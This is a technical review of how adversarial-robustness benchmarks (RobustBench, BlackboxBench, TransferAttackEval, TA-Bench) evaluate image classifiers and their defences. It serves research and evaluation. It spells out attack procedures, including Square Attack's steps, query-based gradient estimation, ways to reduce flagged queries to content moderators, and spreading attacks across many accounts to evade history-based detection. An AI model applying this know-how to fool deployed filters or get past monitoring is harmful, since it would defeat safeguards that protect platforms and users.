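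Developers who submit a model must have a public paper and share the model's weights with the organisers, who rerun the evaluation. The organisers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark that entry as unverified.

Anyone may then attack a listed model by other means. If an outside attack gets a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower number as the "best known" figure. The organisers themselves lowered the figure for Xiao's model. Its developers had reported 52.4%, and AutoAttack had reduced that to 18.50%. Because Square Attack had done suspiciously well compared with the white-box attacks, the organisers ran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns the tester when Square Attack does suspiciously well in this comparison.

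### The leading results

| Leaderboard | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, 2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, 2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L (Xu, 2024) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

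These figures come from the *RobustBench* model list and were probably still current in mid-2026. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked Bartoldson's model first on CIFAR-10, and in July Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy, so the best model's 73.71% is a large improvement. The well-known adversarially trained model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. Attackers can still fool the best CIFAR-10 model on about one in five of the images it first classifies correctly. On ImageNet, the top model leads the second by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000, so their order means very little.

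How much clean accuracy a robust model loses depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. Bartoldson's model is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary classifier on the list, but that classifier is smaller and far from the state of the art. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel found reaches 99.50%. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found average losses between 3.5 points (CIFAR-10 under L2) and 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). About half of those pairings are approximate, and the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points with exact matches only. The robust model had the higher clean accuracy in just two of the 184 pairings, by 0.4 points each time.

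Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. In an example from the *RobustBench* documentation, an ordinary model classified 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged images correctly, while three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across all the types of accidental damage, but the exception for fog would matter to a firm that makes cameras for foggy roads.

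### The cost of further gains

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether bigger models and more data would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated images. Then they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

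N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and data set grow, but E does not. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, and better images lower E.

The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. The paper's record model took a little over 10^21, so the estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude and could be badly wrong. I still think reaching 90% by brute force is impractical, because no plausible error in the exponent would change that.

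Better use of computing power helped more. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier teams had balanced model size and the amount of data poorly. Correcting this let them match the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when running the model. They then set a new record using more computation and 300 million generated images.

They also ran a small study in which people labelled the images that AutoAttack had altered to attack their best model. People too agreed with the original labels only about 90% of the time, because some altered images no longer looked like what their labels said. RobustBench's organisers chose ε on the assumption that the correct label would stay the same. If that assumption fails for one image in ten, the highest realistic score on CIFAR-10 is about 90%, and a score of 73.71% is about 16 points below the maximum instead of 26. The same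 problem affects any platform that uses the 8/255 budget on its own small images.

### Tuning a defence to the test

The main objection to RobustBench is that a fixed test encourages developers to tailor their defences to it. They know all four attacks and their settings. Even without meaning to, someone who trains twenty versions of a defence and submits the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to pick a version on which those four attacks happen to do badly. If Tramèr and colleagues are right that adaptive attacks always need tuning by hand, no fixed set of attacks can fully solve this.

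The organisers accept the point. They reply that the restrictions keep out the defences whose robustness AutoAttack is most likely to overestimate, and that outside attacks can correct the scores of the rest.

MeanSparse, a 2024 method, supports both sides. It takes a model that has already had adversarial training and suppresses small variations in its internal features. In the AutoAttack scores that Bunzel collected, MeanSparse models come first on all four leaderboards, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity and 62.12% on ImageNet. On the *RobustBench* list, the same models score 2.2 to 3.2 points lower, with 73.10% and 58.92% on those two leaderboards, and lead none of the four. *RobustBench* does not explain the reductions, but the most likely reason is a stronger outside attack. On every leaderboard, the corrected score is slightly below that of a model with the same architecture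 and no MeanSparse, so the whole apparent gain seems to have come from making AutoAttack less effective.

Correcting scores works, at least when someone submits an outside evaluation. The *RobustBench* paper criticises an earlier site, RobustML, for relying entirely on outside evaluations, which did not arrive often enough. RobustBench can fall back on AutoAttack, but it still depends on volunteers to correct the scores. Researchers tend to attack the leading models, so they may never try an adaptive attack on the one in fortieth place. I therefore think an AutoAttack score with no outside evaluation may be a few points too high, and more than that if the defence does anything unusual.

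*Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, describes a finding that TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. A model trained with TRADES can satisfy all of RobustBench's restrictions, so those restrictions do not rule out masking. The review also covers defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. Researchers have shown that flawed gradients and single random trials inflated the published robustness of these defences.

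Some researchers trim AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB because it posed no threat to the models tested, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Dropping FAB is probably harmless for conventional adversarially trained models, as the figures for Carmon's model suggest, but FAB was the strongest single attack on Wang and Zhang's model. A platform's operators can't know in advance which kind of model a user will submit, so they should keep all four attacks.

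Weaker attacks can also exaggerate the difference between two defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares a new method, A3, with an older one, RiFT, on the same CIFAR-10 network. A3 leads by 6.0 points under 20 steps of PGD (58.36% versus 52.32%), but by only 1.9 points under AutoAttack (50.59% versus 48.74%). Combining several attacks still overstates robustness if they are all weak. A3's worst-case score over the unaltered images and four older attacks was 53.32%, which is 2.7 points above its AutoAttack score.

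Others find AutoAttack too strong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses simpler attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without special training below 10% accuracy. It also cites complaints that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Such low accuracies make ordinary models hard to rank, but a smaller ε would solve this better than a weaker attack, which a model can survive without being robust. Detectability matters more for a system like SenseTime's, which puts a filter in front of the model. RobustBench tests the model alone, so its score doesn't measure how well the two would work together.

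Most of these difficulties would shrink if adaptive attacks took little effort. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes a program that chooses the set of attacks automatically. Because the program uses the same components as AutoAttack, it can find a better combination of them but not the new idea that an unfamiliar defence may require. The more ambitious *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether a language model can break published image defences on its own, by producing 1,000 altered images for each defence within a set budget. A language model that did this reliably would undercut the claim that adaptive attacks need a human expert, and RobustBench could then run an adaptive attack against every entry instead of waiting for volunteers.

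## How BlackboxBench measures resistance to query attacks

BlackboxBench, a public benchmark from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, tests models against attackers who can only send them inputs. RobustBench gives no separate score for such attacks. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) designed BlackboxBench to rank attacks rather than models, but the same runs also show how well each model resists them.

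BlackboxBench includes 29 query attacks. Sixteen are score-based and use the model's confidence in each label. The other 13 use only the final label. Both kinds can be used against an online service that returns "cat, 87%". Only the second kind can be used against a face scanner that either opens a gate or keeps it shut.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

With confidence values, an attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging one number at a time. For the i-th number in the image, this finite-difference estimate is

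∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

where L is a loss computed from the confidence values, h is a small change, and e_i applies it to the i-th number alone. At two queries per number, the cost grows in proportion to the size of the image, from 1,568 queries for a 28 by 28 greyscale digit to 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The attacker also needs a new gradient after every step, so 100 steps on the photograph would take about 30 million queries.

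NES, one of the attacks in BlackboxBench, needs fewer queries because it tries only a few random directions, each of which changes every pixel at once. But its gradient estimate gets worse as images get larger. With 100 random directions, a step along the estimate raises the loss roughly √(100/d) times as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. This ratio is 18% for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.6% for the photograph.

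Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels across and found that attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. More pixels make the gradient harder to estimate, but they also give the attacker more pixel values to change.

### Square Attack

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search instead. Under an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

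1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original image.
3. The attacker sends the new image to the model and computes the margin, which is the confidence in the correct label minus the highest confidence in any wrong one.
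4. If the margin has shrunk, the attacker keeps the square. Otherwise the attacker discards it.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%, a margin of 50 points. A square that changes these to 62% and 25% cuts the margin to 37 points, so the attacker keeps it. If the next square would raise the margin to 44 points, with probabilities of 66% and 22%, the attacker drops it.

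In an attack of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If the first square covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph, it is 50 pixels wide, and the last ones are 3 pixels wide.

Gradient masking can't stop Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that on ImageNet it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L-infinity attack.

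### HopSkipJump

Without confidence values, the attacker can't compute a margin. Most small changes to the input don't change the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. A slight change can flip the label only near the decision boundary, so label-only attacks search mostly there.

HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019) starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, usually the original mixed with enough random noise to change the label. It then repeats three steps.

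First, the attacker finds the boundary by binary search. They try the image halfway between the altered one and the original, keep the half that contains the change of label, and halve it again.

Next, the attacker estimates the gradient's direction at the boundary point x_t:

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δ·u_b) u_b

Here u_1 to u_B are random directions of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the model answers wrongly and −1 if it answers correctly. Directions that lead to a wrong answer count for, and the rest count against, so the average points roughly into the region where the model errs. (The full version subtracts the average of φ first, which reduces the noise when the point isn't exactly on the boundary.)

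Finally, the attacker moves in that direction. If the step lands on an image the model gets right, the attacker halves the step until the model errs again. The next binary search starts from this new image and usually ends closer to the original.

B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number. Not counting the queries for the other two steps, 1,000 queries are enough for five full rounds and 20,000 are enough for 44.

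Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with two older label-only attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median L2 distance between the original and altered images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and a smaller distance is better for the attacker.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
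| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump performs best throughout, but the other two attacks swap ranks between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. Under the L-infinity norm, HopSkipJump's median distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. At RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), it would have failed on at least half the images after 5,000 queries and succeeded on at least half after 20,000.

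### What BlackboxBench runs

BlackboxBench has grown a good deal since an earlier release, which had 15 query attacks according to SRIBD, a big-data research institute in Shenzhen. The larger set covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, so a platform that copies it in 2026 would still need to add newer ones.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images | All 10,000 test images | 1,000, one for each label |
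| Ordinary target models | 4 | 5 |
| Adversarially trained target models | 2 | 3 |

BlackboxBench limits perturbations to 0.03 under the L-infinity norm or 3 under the L2 norm. The L-infinity limit is nearly twice what RobustBench allows on ImageNet, so the two benchmarks' ImageNet scores aren't comparable. BlackboxBench allows 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted attacks, because most targeted attacks would not have fooled the model on a single image with only 10,000.

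For each run, Zheng and colleagues report the attack success rate on images the model classified correctly before the attack, along with the average and median number of queries. They ran 1,618 evaluations of query attacks.

Converting a success rate into robust accuracy requires the model's clean accuracy, which BlackboxBench seems to misreport for its two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. It lists 60.75% and 62.80%, but another adversarially trained model with the same architecture, which it uses for transfer attacks, has 89.69%. The two low figures may be robust accuracies entered in the wrong column. A 20% success rate would mean a robust accuracy of 49% if clean accuracy were 60.75%, but 72% if it were 90%.

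### Results on undefended models

CISA was the best label-only attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, with the highest success rate and the lowest average query count under both norms, for targeted and untargeted attacks. Among score-based attacks, MCG performed best and PRGF was a close second.

All three use a surrogate model. CISA, for example, first builds an altered image on the surrogate and then refines it with queries to the target. Among the score-based attacks that don't use a surrogate, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method.

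A "query" score from CISA or MCG is therefore partly a transfer score. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared attacks that build images on several surrogates and refine them with queries with attacks that skip the refinement. Across 17 settings, the queries added little or nothing. The two results are compatible if the surrogate accounts for most of the attacks' success. I think a platform that reports separate query and transfer scores should run at least one query attack with no surrogate, such as Square Attack, and list the surrogate-assisted attacks separately.

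Attack success depended heavily on the perturbation budget. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, no score-based attack fooled ResNet-50 on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other score-based attack succeeded on 100%.

Most attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often against ConvNeXt and ViT than against the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues plotted the models' decision boundaries and found them more broken up in the older models, which leaves more images close to a boundary. Images that resisted every attack, or nearly every one, tended to lie far from any boundary.

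Despite these differences between images, 1,000 photographs are enough to compare attacks whose results are far apart. When Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000, the overall results varied little and the ranking stayed the same. Comparing two models whose scores are a point or two apart would still take more images.

### Results on defended models

Zheng and colleagues also attacked defended ImageNet models, using targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. They tested two adversarially trained networks and two defences that need no retraining, RND and AAA. RND adds random noise to each input. AAA adjusts the model's confidence values so that a score-based attacker moves in the wrong direction.

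CISA was the best label-only attack on the undefended model, but SFA and RayS, two random searches, did best on the defended models, succeeding on more than 70% of images against every defence. Three attacks related to HopSkipJump succeeded on about 40% of images, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. A platform that picked its attack from the undefended results could easily choose the wrong one for a defended model.

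CISA's reliance on a surrogate may explain part of this, since an ordinary surrogate is a poor guide to an adversarially trained target. But it can't be the whole explanation, because MCG also uses a surrogate and still ranked first among score-based attacks, with a success rate only 10% to 15% below its result on the undefended model. It probably helps that MCG keeps retraining its surrogate on the target's outputs.

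Adversarial training greatly reduced the attack success rate but barely changed the number of queries that a successful attack took. With random noise, attackers needed many more queries but ended up with nearly the same success rate as without it. Random noise could therefore look as good as adversarial training at a low query budget, but the difference would show at a higher budget.

### Choosing the query budget

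Suppose a buyer requires 60% robust accuracy against query attacks, and a platform measures one model at three query budgets.

| Queries per image | Robust accuracy | Meets the 60% requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 65% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 50% | No |

The model, the attack and ε are the same in every row. If accuracy falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 60% at about 2,150 queries. A seller who can choose the budget will pick 1,000 and pass, so a requirement of "60% against query attacks" needs to specify a query budget.

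Reporting the whole curve of scores against query budget is better than reporting one point, but Square Attack makes the curve harder to measure because it fits its schedule of shrinking squares to the planned number of queries. After 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run, it is still using fairly large squares, while a run planned for 1,000 would already have reached the smallest. A tester who takes the 1,000-query score from the longer run may therefore overstate the model's robustness at that budget. Running the attack separately for each budget avoids this problem but takes more queries.

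The right query budget depends on the deployment. In 2019, Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes, so a 1,000-query test would be too easy. At a gate that takes five seconds to check a face, 10,000 attempts would take about 14 hours, and someone would probably notice the attack.

### Medians that leave out the failures

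BlackboxBench's average and median query counts include only successful attacks. This is reasonable for comparing two attacks that succeed about equally often, but it can mislead readers comparing models.

Suppose an attack fools a model on 900 of 1,000 images, with a median of 800 queries per successful attack. The developer hardens the model, and the same attack now succeeds on only 100 images. These are probably the easiest ones, so the median might drop to 90 queries. The hardened model resists the attack on 900 images instead of 100, but judged by the median alone, it looks almost nine times easier to attack.

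One remedy is to count every failed attack as needing more queries than the budget allows. The first model's median then rises somewhat, and the hardened model's median becomes "more than 10,000" because the attack failed on over half the images.

Zheng and colleagues compare model designs by dividing the average query count by the success rate, which only partly solves the problem. If attacks on one model average 1,800 queries and succeed 90% of the time, the ratio is 2,000. If attacks on a second model average 300 queries and succeed 20% of the time, the ratio is 1,500. By this measure the second model is easier to attack, although 80% of the attacks on it fail.

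### Queries that raise an alarm

Most benchmarks count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that filter out bad content. A social network doesn't mind if somebody uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account after a few indecent ones. They write the attacker's cost as

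cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter catches, and c_0 and c_flagged are the costs of an ordinary query and the extra cost of a caught one.

The researchers tested six existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original label as the forbidden one. They measured the median number of queries each attack needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L-infinity distance of 8/255.

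| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

HopSkipJump's share is about half because its random directions start from the boundary, and roughly half of them land on the side where the filter works.

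Debenedetti and colleagues then used published moderation rules to estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. In their test on a commercial detector of indecent images, RayS needed 172 flagged queries per image, enough to use up about 25 accounts at seven violations each. A version they redesigned to make fewer flagged queries needed 79, or about 12 accounts.

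The redesign worked less well under the L2 norm. It reduced flagged queries, but the stealthiest versions made hundreds of times more queries in total. The three researchers doubt that such attacks would be worthwhile against a real system.

The commercial detector was also harder to fool than the laboratory models. RayS needed changes of 32/255, which a person can see. Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding is the likely reason. Real services accept 8-bit images, in which a pixel can't change by less than 1/255, while many attacks rely on much smaller changes. A platform that feeds unrounded numbers into the model may therefore make a deployed model look weaker than it is.

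For a content filter, I would report robust accuracy by both total and flagged queries, for instance after 10,000 queries in total and after 100 flagged ones. The flagged count matters much less for a model on a device the attacker owns, because nobody is monitoring the queries.

### Defences that remember earlier queries

A query attack sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, and several defences now work this way. One stores a short fingerprint of every incoming image, computed so that similar images have overlapping fingerprints. If a new image's fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one, the service treats the image as part of an attack and can reject it or suspend the account.

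The defences did very well in early tests because standard query attacks don't hide their repetition. Other researchers then wrote adaptive attacks that use the service's rejections to determine how different each query has to be, and these beat defences that had seemed secure. Developers responded with new versions, and claimed that the strongest of those adaptive attacks had a 0% success rate against three of them. Outside researchers found that two of the three were vulnerable under the L-infinity norm, while the third resisted attacks of that kind.

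Like an input filter, a history-based defence leaves the model unchanged, so a platform should score the model with the defence off and then with it on, using an adaptive attack when it is on. The platform also has to report how many accounts the attacker may use, since a service that compares queries only within one account will miss an attack spread over fifty. Comparing queries across all accounts addresses this, but it raises the chance of blocking innocent people who upload the same popular picture.

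## How TransferAttackEval and TA-Bench measure transfer attacks

A transfer attacker works offline and may send the target model only one image, so monitoring for bursts of similar queries would not detect the attack. Two public benchmarks measure how well such attacks work on image classifiers. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents TransferAttackEval, and *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench. Both benchmarks are designed to rank attacks, but their results also show how much a target's score depends on the surrogate.

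### Why an attack on one model fools another

The simplest explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn similar things, so a change that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by attacking CIFAR-10 images in 264 ways, using 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and measuring the cosine similarity between the resulting changes. A score of 1 means two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Changes made on models with L-infinity adversarial training had an average similarity of 0.23 to one another, while two random directions in an image of 3,072 numbers would typically score within about 0.02 of zero. This evidence is fairly weak because the average probably includes pairs of attacks on the same model, and ordinary models scored lower.

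Another explanation is that networks share intermediate features, such as textures and shapes, even when their final layers differ. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks on a middle layer of the surrogate transferred best, and attacks on the last layer transferred much worse. FIA, which distorts the middle-layer features that matter most to the surrogate's decision, fooled Inception-v3 on 88.4% of images, compared with 43.6% for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). But AA, which uses a cruder measure of feature change, transferred worse than PGD, so disrupting features isn't enough by itself.

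*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) compares making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data. On this view, an attack can overfit the surrogate by exploiting quirks that no other model has. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this in momentum attacks, which reached their best transfer rates within 10 steps and then often got worse.

Similarity between the surrogate and target models can't fully explain how well attacks transfer. Zhao and colleagues altered a ResNet-50 surrogate in five ways and used each version to attack DenseNet-121. Attacks from the most successful version, IAA, fooled the target on 99.5% of images, although IAA's outputs were the least similar to the target's and it classified only 34.9% of clean images correctly. A common explanation is that a smoother surrogate, whose outputs change more gradually, has gradients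 that depend less on features specific to that model. However, six surrogates and one target provide limited evidence, and two of the alterations didn't change the measured properties.

### The momentum iterative method

Plain iterative attacks follow only the current gradient. The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, adds up the gradients from earlier steps as well:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(f(x_t), y) / ‖∇L(f(x_t), y)‖₁

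x_{t+1} = P[ x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}) ]

Here f is the surrogate, g is the accumulated gradient and μ sets how much of it to keep. P, α and L mean the same as in PGD. The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by this sum stops one unusually large gradient from dominating g.

Suppose one pixel's gradient, after this division, is 5, 4, −2 and 5 millionths over four steps. A plain attack moves the pixel up, up, down and up. With μ = 1, the running totals are 5, 9, 7 and 12, so the momentum attack moves it up every time. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method's inventors argued that this steadies the search and helps it escape weak local maxima.

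*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests transferability on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It builds every attack on ResNet-50 and runs the iterative ones for 10 steps. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
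| Iterative, no momentum | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

The plain iterative attack almost always fooled its surrogate model but transferred worse than a single-step attack. Adding momentum kept the attack as strong on the surrogate and roughly doubled its success rate on Inception-v3 and ViT, a vision transformer. Variance tuning, which also corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, raised the success rate further.

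Wang and colleagues published averages of 27.7% without momentum and 38.3% with it, but these include the white-box result on the surrogate itself. The averages over the other 12 targets are 21.7% and 33.1%.

### Transformations, altered surrogates and ensembles

An attacker can transform the image before computing each gradient, so that the adversarial change has to work on many versions of the image. DI resizes and pads the image at random, while TI shifts it by a few pixels. In TransferAttackEval, DI with five transformed copies per step raised the success rate from 43.6% to 69.8% on Inception-v3 and from 21.2% to 36.9% on ViT.

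The attacker can also alter the surrogate. SGM sends more of the gradient through a network's skip connections, which carry a signal past some of its layers. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and with light adversarial training it raised the success rate on ViT to 63.1%. But the gain depends on the rest of the attack. In TA-Bench, RFA combined with a plain iterative attack cut the targets' average accuracy from 87.79% to 47.49%. With a stronger attack, the ordinary surrogate did better, reducing accuracy to 35.70%, compared with 43.00% for RFA.

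An ensemble attack combines several surrogates, for instance by averaging their logits, and looks for an input change that fools the combination. This should prevent overfitting to one model, but more surrogates don't always help. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested their own defended model, the best attack using an ensemble of four surrogates reduced its accuracy to 91.7%, while the best attack using a single surrogate reduced it to 88.6%.

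### The two designs

| | TransferAttackEval | TA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 23, plus PGD | More than 30 |
| Surrogates | Four convolutional networks; ResNet-50 for the main results | Ten models, including four vision transformers |
| Targets | The four networks, ViT and 11 defences | The same ten models and 15 others |
| Images | 5,000 from ImageNet | 5,000 from ImageNet |
| L-infinity budget | 16/255, with extra tests at 8/255 | 8/255 |
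| L2 budget | None | 5 |
| Steps | 10 with momentum, 50 for other iterative attacks | 100 |
| Main score | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
| Image quality | Five measures and a user study | None |

Even the smaller L-infinity budget is twice the one RobustBench uses on ImageNet. Halving TransferAttackEval's budget to 8/255 cut PGD's success rate on DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 53.9%.

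TransferAttackEval and TA-Bench both discarded images that their main models misclassified before the attack. Those models therefore have 100% clean accuracy on the remaining images, and a TA-Bench accuracy of 60% does not mean 60% robust accuracy on a full test set. The remaining images are probably also easier than average, because several networks all classified them correctly.

The filtering didn't cover the defended models, which makes some of TransferAttackEval's success rates misleading. One adversarially trained model had 77.8% clean accuracy on the chosen images, so it got 22.2% wrong without any attack. PGD's success rate against it was 22.1%, even though the attack had essentially no effect.

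TransferAttackEval also includes Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data are unknown. PGD images changed its top label 55% of the time, compared with 94% for images from GAPF, an attack that trains a network to generate the perturbations. Zhao and colleagues counted any change of label because the service doesn't use ImageNet's labels, so a switch from "dog" to a particular breed would count as a success. They sent only 100 images per attack, so the 55% has a margin of error of about ten points.

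### Faults in earlier comparisons

Zhao and colleagues found that researchers often gave a new attack more computation than the attacks they compared it with. VT, which adds random noise, had seemed better than the older DI because it averaged gradients over 20 copies of the image while DI used one. On one pair of models, VT scored 68.62% and DI scored 65.38%, but DI reached 76.46% when it also used 20 copies.

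Earlier studies also tended to run every attack for the same few steps. That suits momentum attacks, but other attacks need more steps to converge. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the transfer success rate against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack stopped too early or began to overfit.

Li and colleagues tested combinations of simple techniques to find a stronger baseline. The best one combined momentum with random noise, shifting, resizing and dropping patches of the perturbation. It left the target models with 42.42% accuracy on average, compared with 91.58% for the plain iterative attack that many papers had used as a baseline. NAA, a more elaborate feature attack, had seemed impressive because it left them with 72.65% accuracy. Adding it to the stronger baseline gave 42.60%, slightly worse than the baseline alone.

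Choosing targets from one family of models causes a similar problem. Most earlier tests had used only convolutional networks, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models from four types of network. The ranking of the attacks changed, and no adversarial example fooled every model.

Many researchers had also skipped the resizing and cropping that a deployed model normally applies to its inputs. In TA-Bench, restoring these steps raised average accuracy under one attack from 86.16% to 87.79%. A platform that leaves them out will slightly underestimate the target model's robustness.

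Attacks that train a generator rank differently in the two benchmarks. They are the strongest group in TransferAttackEval, but in TA-Bench the best of them reduced accuracy to 52.91%, while the combination of simple techniques reduced it to 31.14%. TransferAttackEval tests each technique separately, so it includes no competing attack as strong as that combination. Its larger perturbation budget also helps generator attacks. One of them, CDA, fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.2% of images at 16/255 but only 45.4% at 8/255, less than plain PGD.

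### Image quality

Two attacks can use the same L-infinity budget and produce very different pictures. TransferAttackEval measures this in five ways:

- PSNR, based on the average squared change to the pixels
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure
- ΔE, the difference in colour
- LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network
- FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images.

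Almost every transfer attack did worse than PGD on these measures. CDA's PSNR was 24.2 decibels against 28.1 for PGD, so its average squared change was nearly two and a half times as large. Ten graduate students judged 3,000 pairs of altered images and also found the images made by generators the most visibly damaged.

CDA's adversarial images were also easy to spot, since almost all of them received the label "harp". Whether a human reviewer would catch an attack matters in some deployments but may not matter at an unattended gate, so a platform should show sample images beside a transfer score.

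### A score for a pair of models

TA-Bench provides the clearest evidence that the surrogate matters. Li and colleagues ran SGM, combined with their strong baseline, on two surrogates and tested the attacks on the same targets. The figures are the targets' accuracy under attack.

| Target model | Surrogate: ResNet-50 | Surrogate: ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 2.72% | 28.32% |
| Inception v3 (convolutional) | 7.92% | 36.40% |
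| BEiT-B (transformer) | 36.82% | 15.60% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 47.66% | 23.26% |

A tester who used only ResNet-50 would conclude that Swin-B was far more robust than VGG-19. With ViT-B, the order reverses.

Suppose a platform tests a firm's vision transformer, which classifies 920 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack. The platform first crafts adversarial images on a public convolutional network, and the target classifies 850 of them correctly (85%). It then trains a second transformer with the firm's architecture and training data but a different random start. When it crafts the images on this surrogate with the same method and budget, the target classifies 600 correctly (60%). Measured over the 920 images the target originally got right, the attack success rates are 7.6% and 34.8%.

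The two scores average 72.5%, which is not accurate for either attacker. The average is also easy to inflate, since adding ten more convolutional surrogates with results of 85% would raise it to 82.9% without any change to the target.

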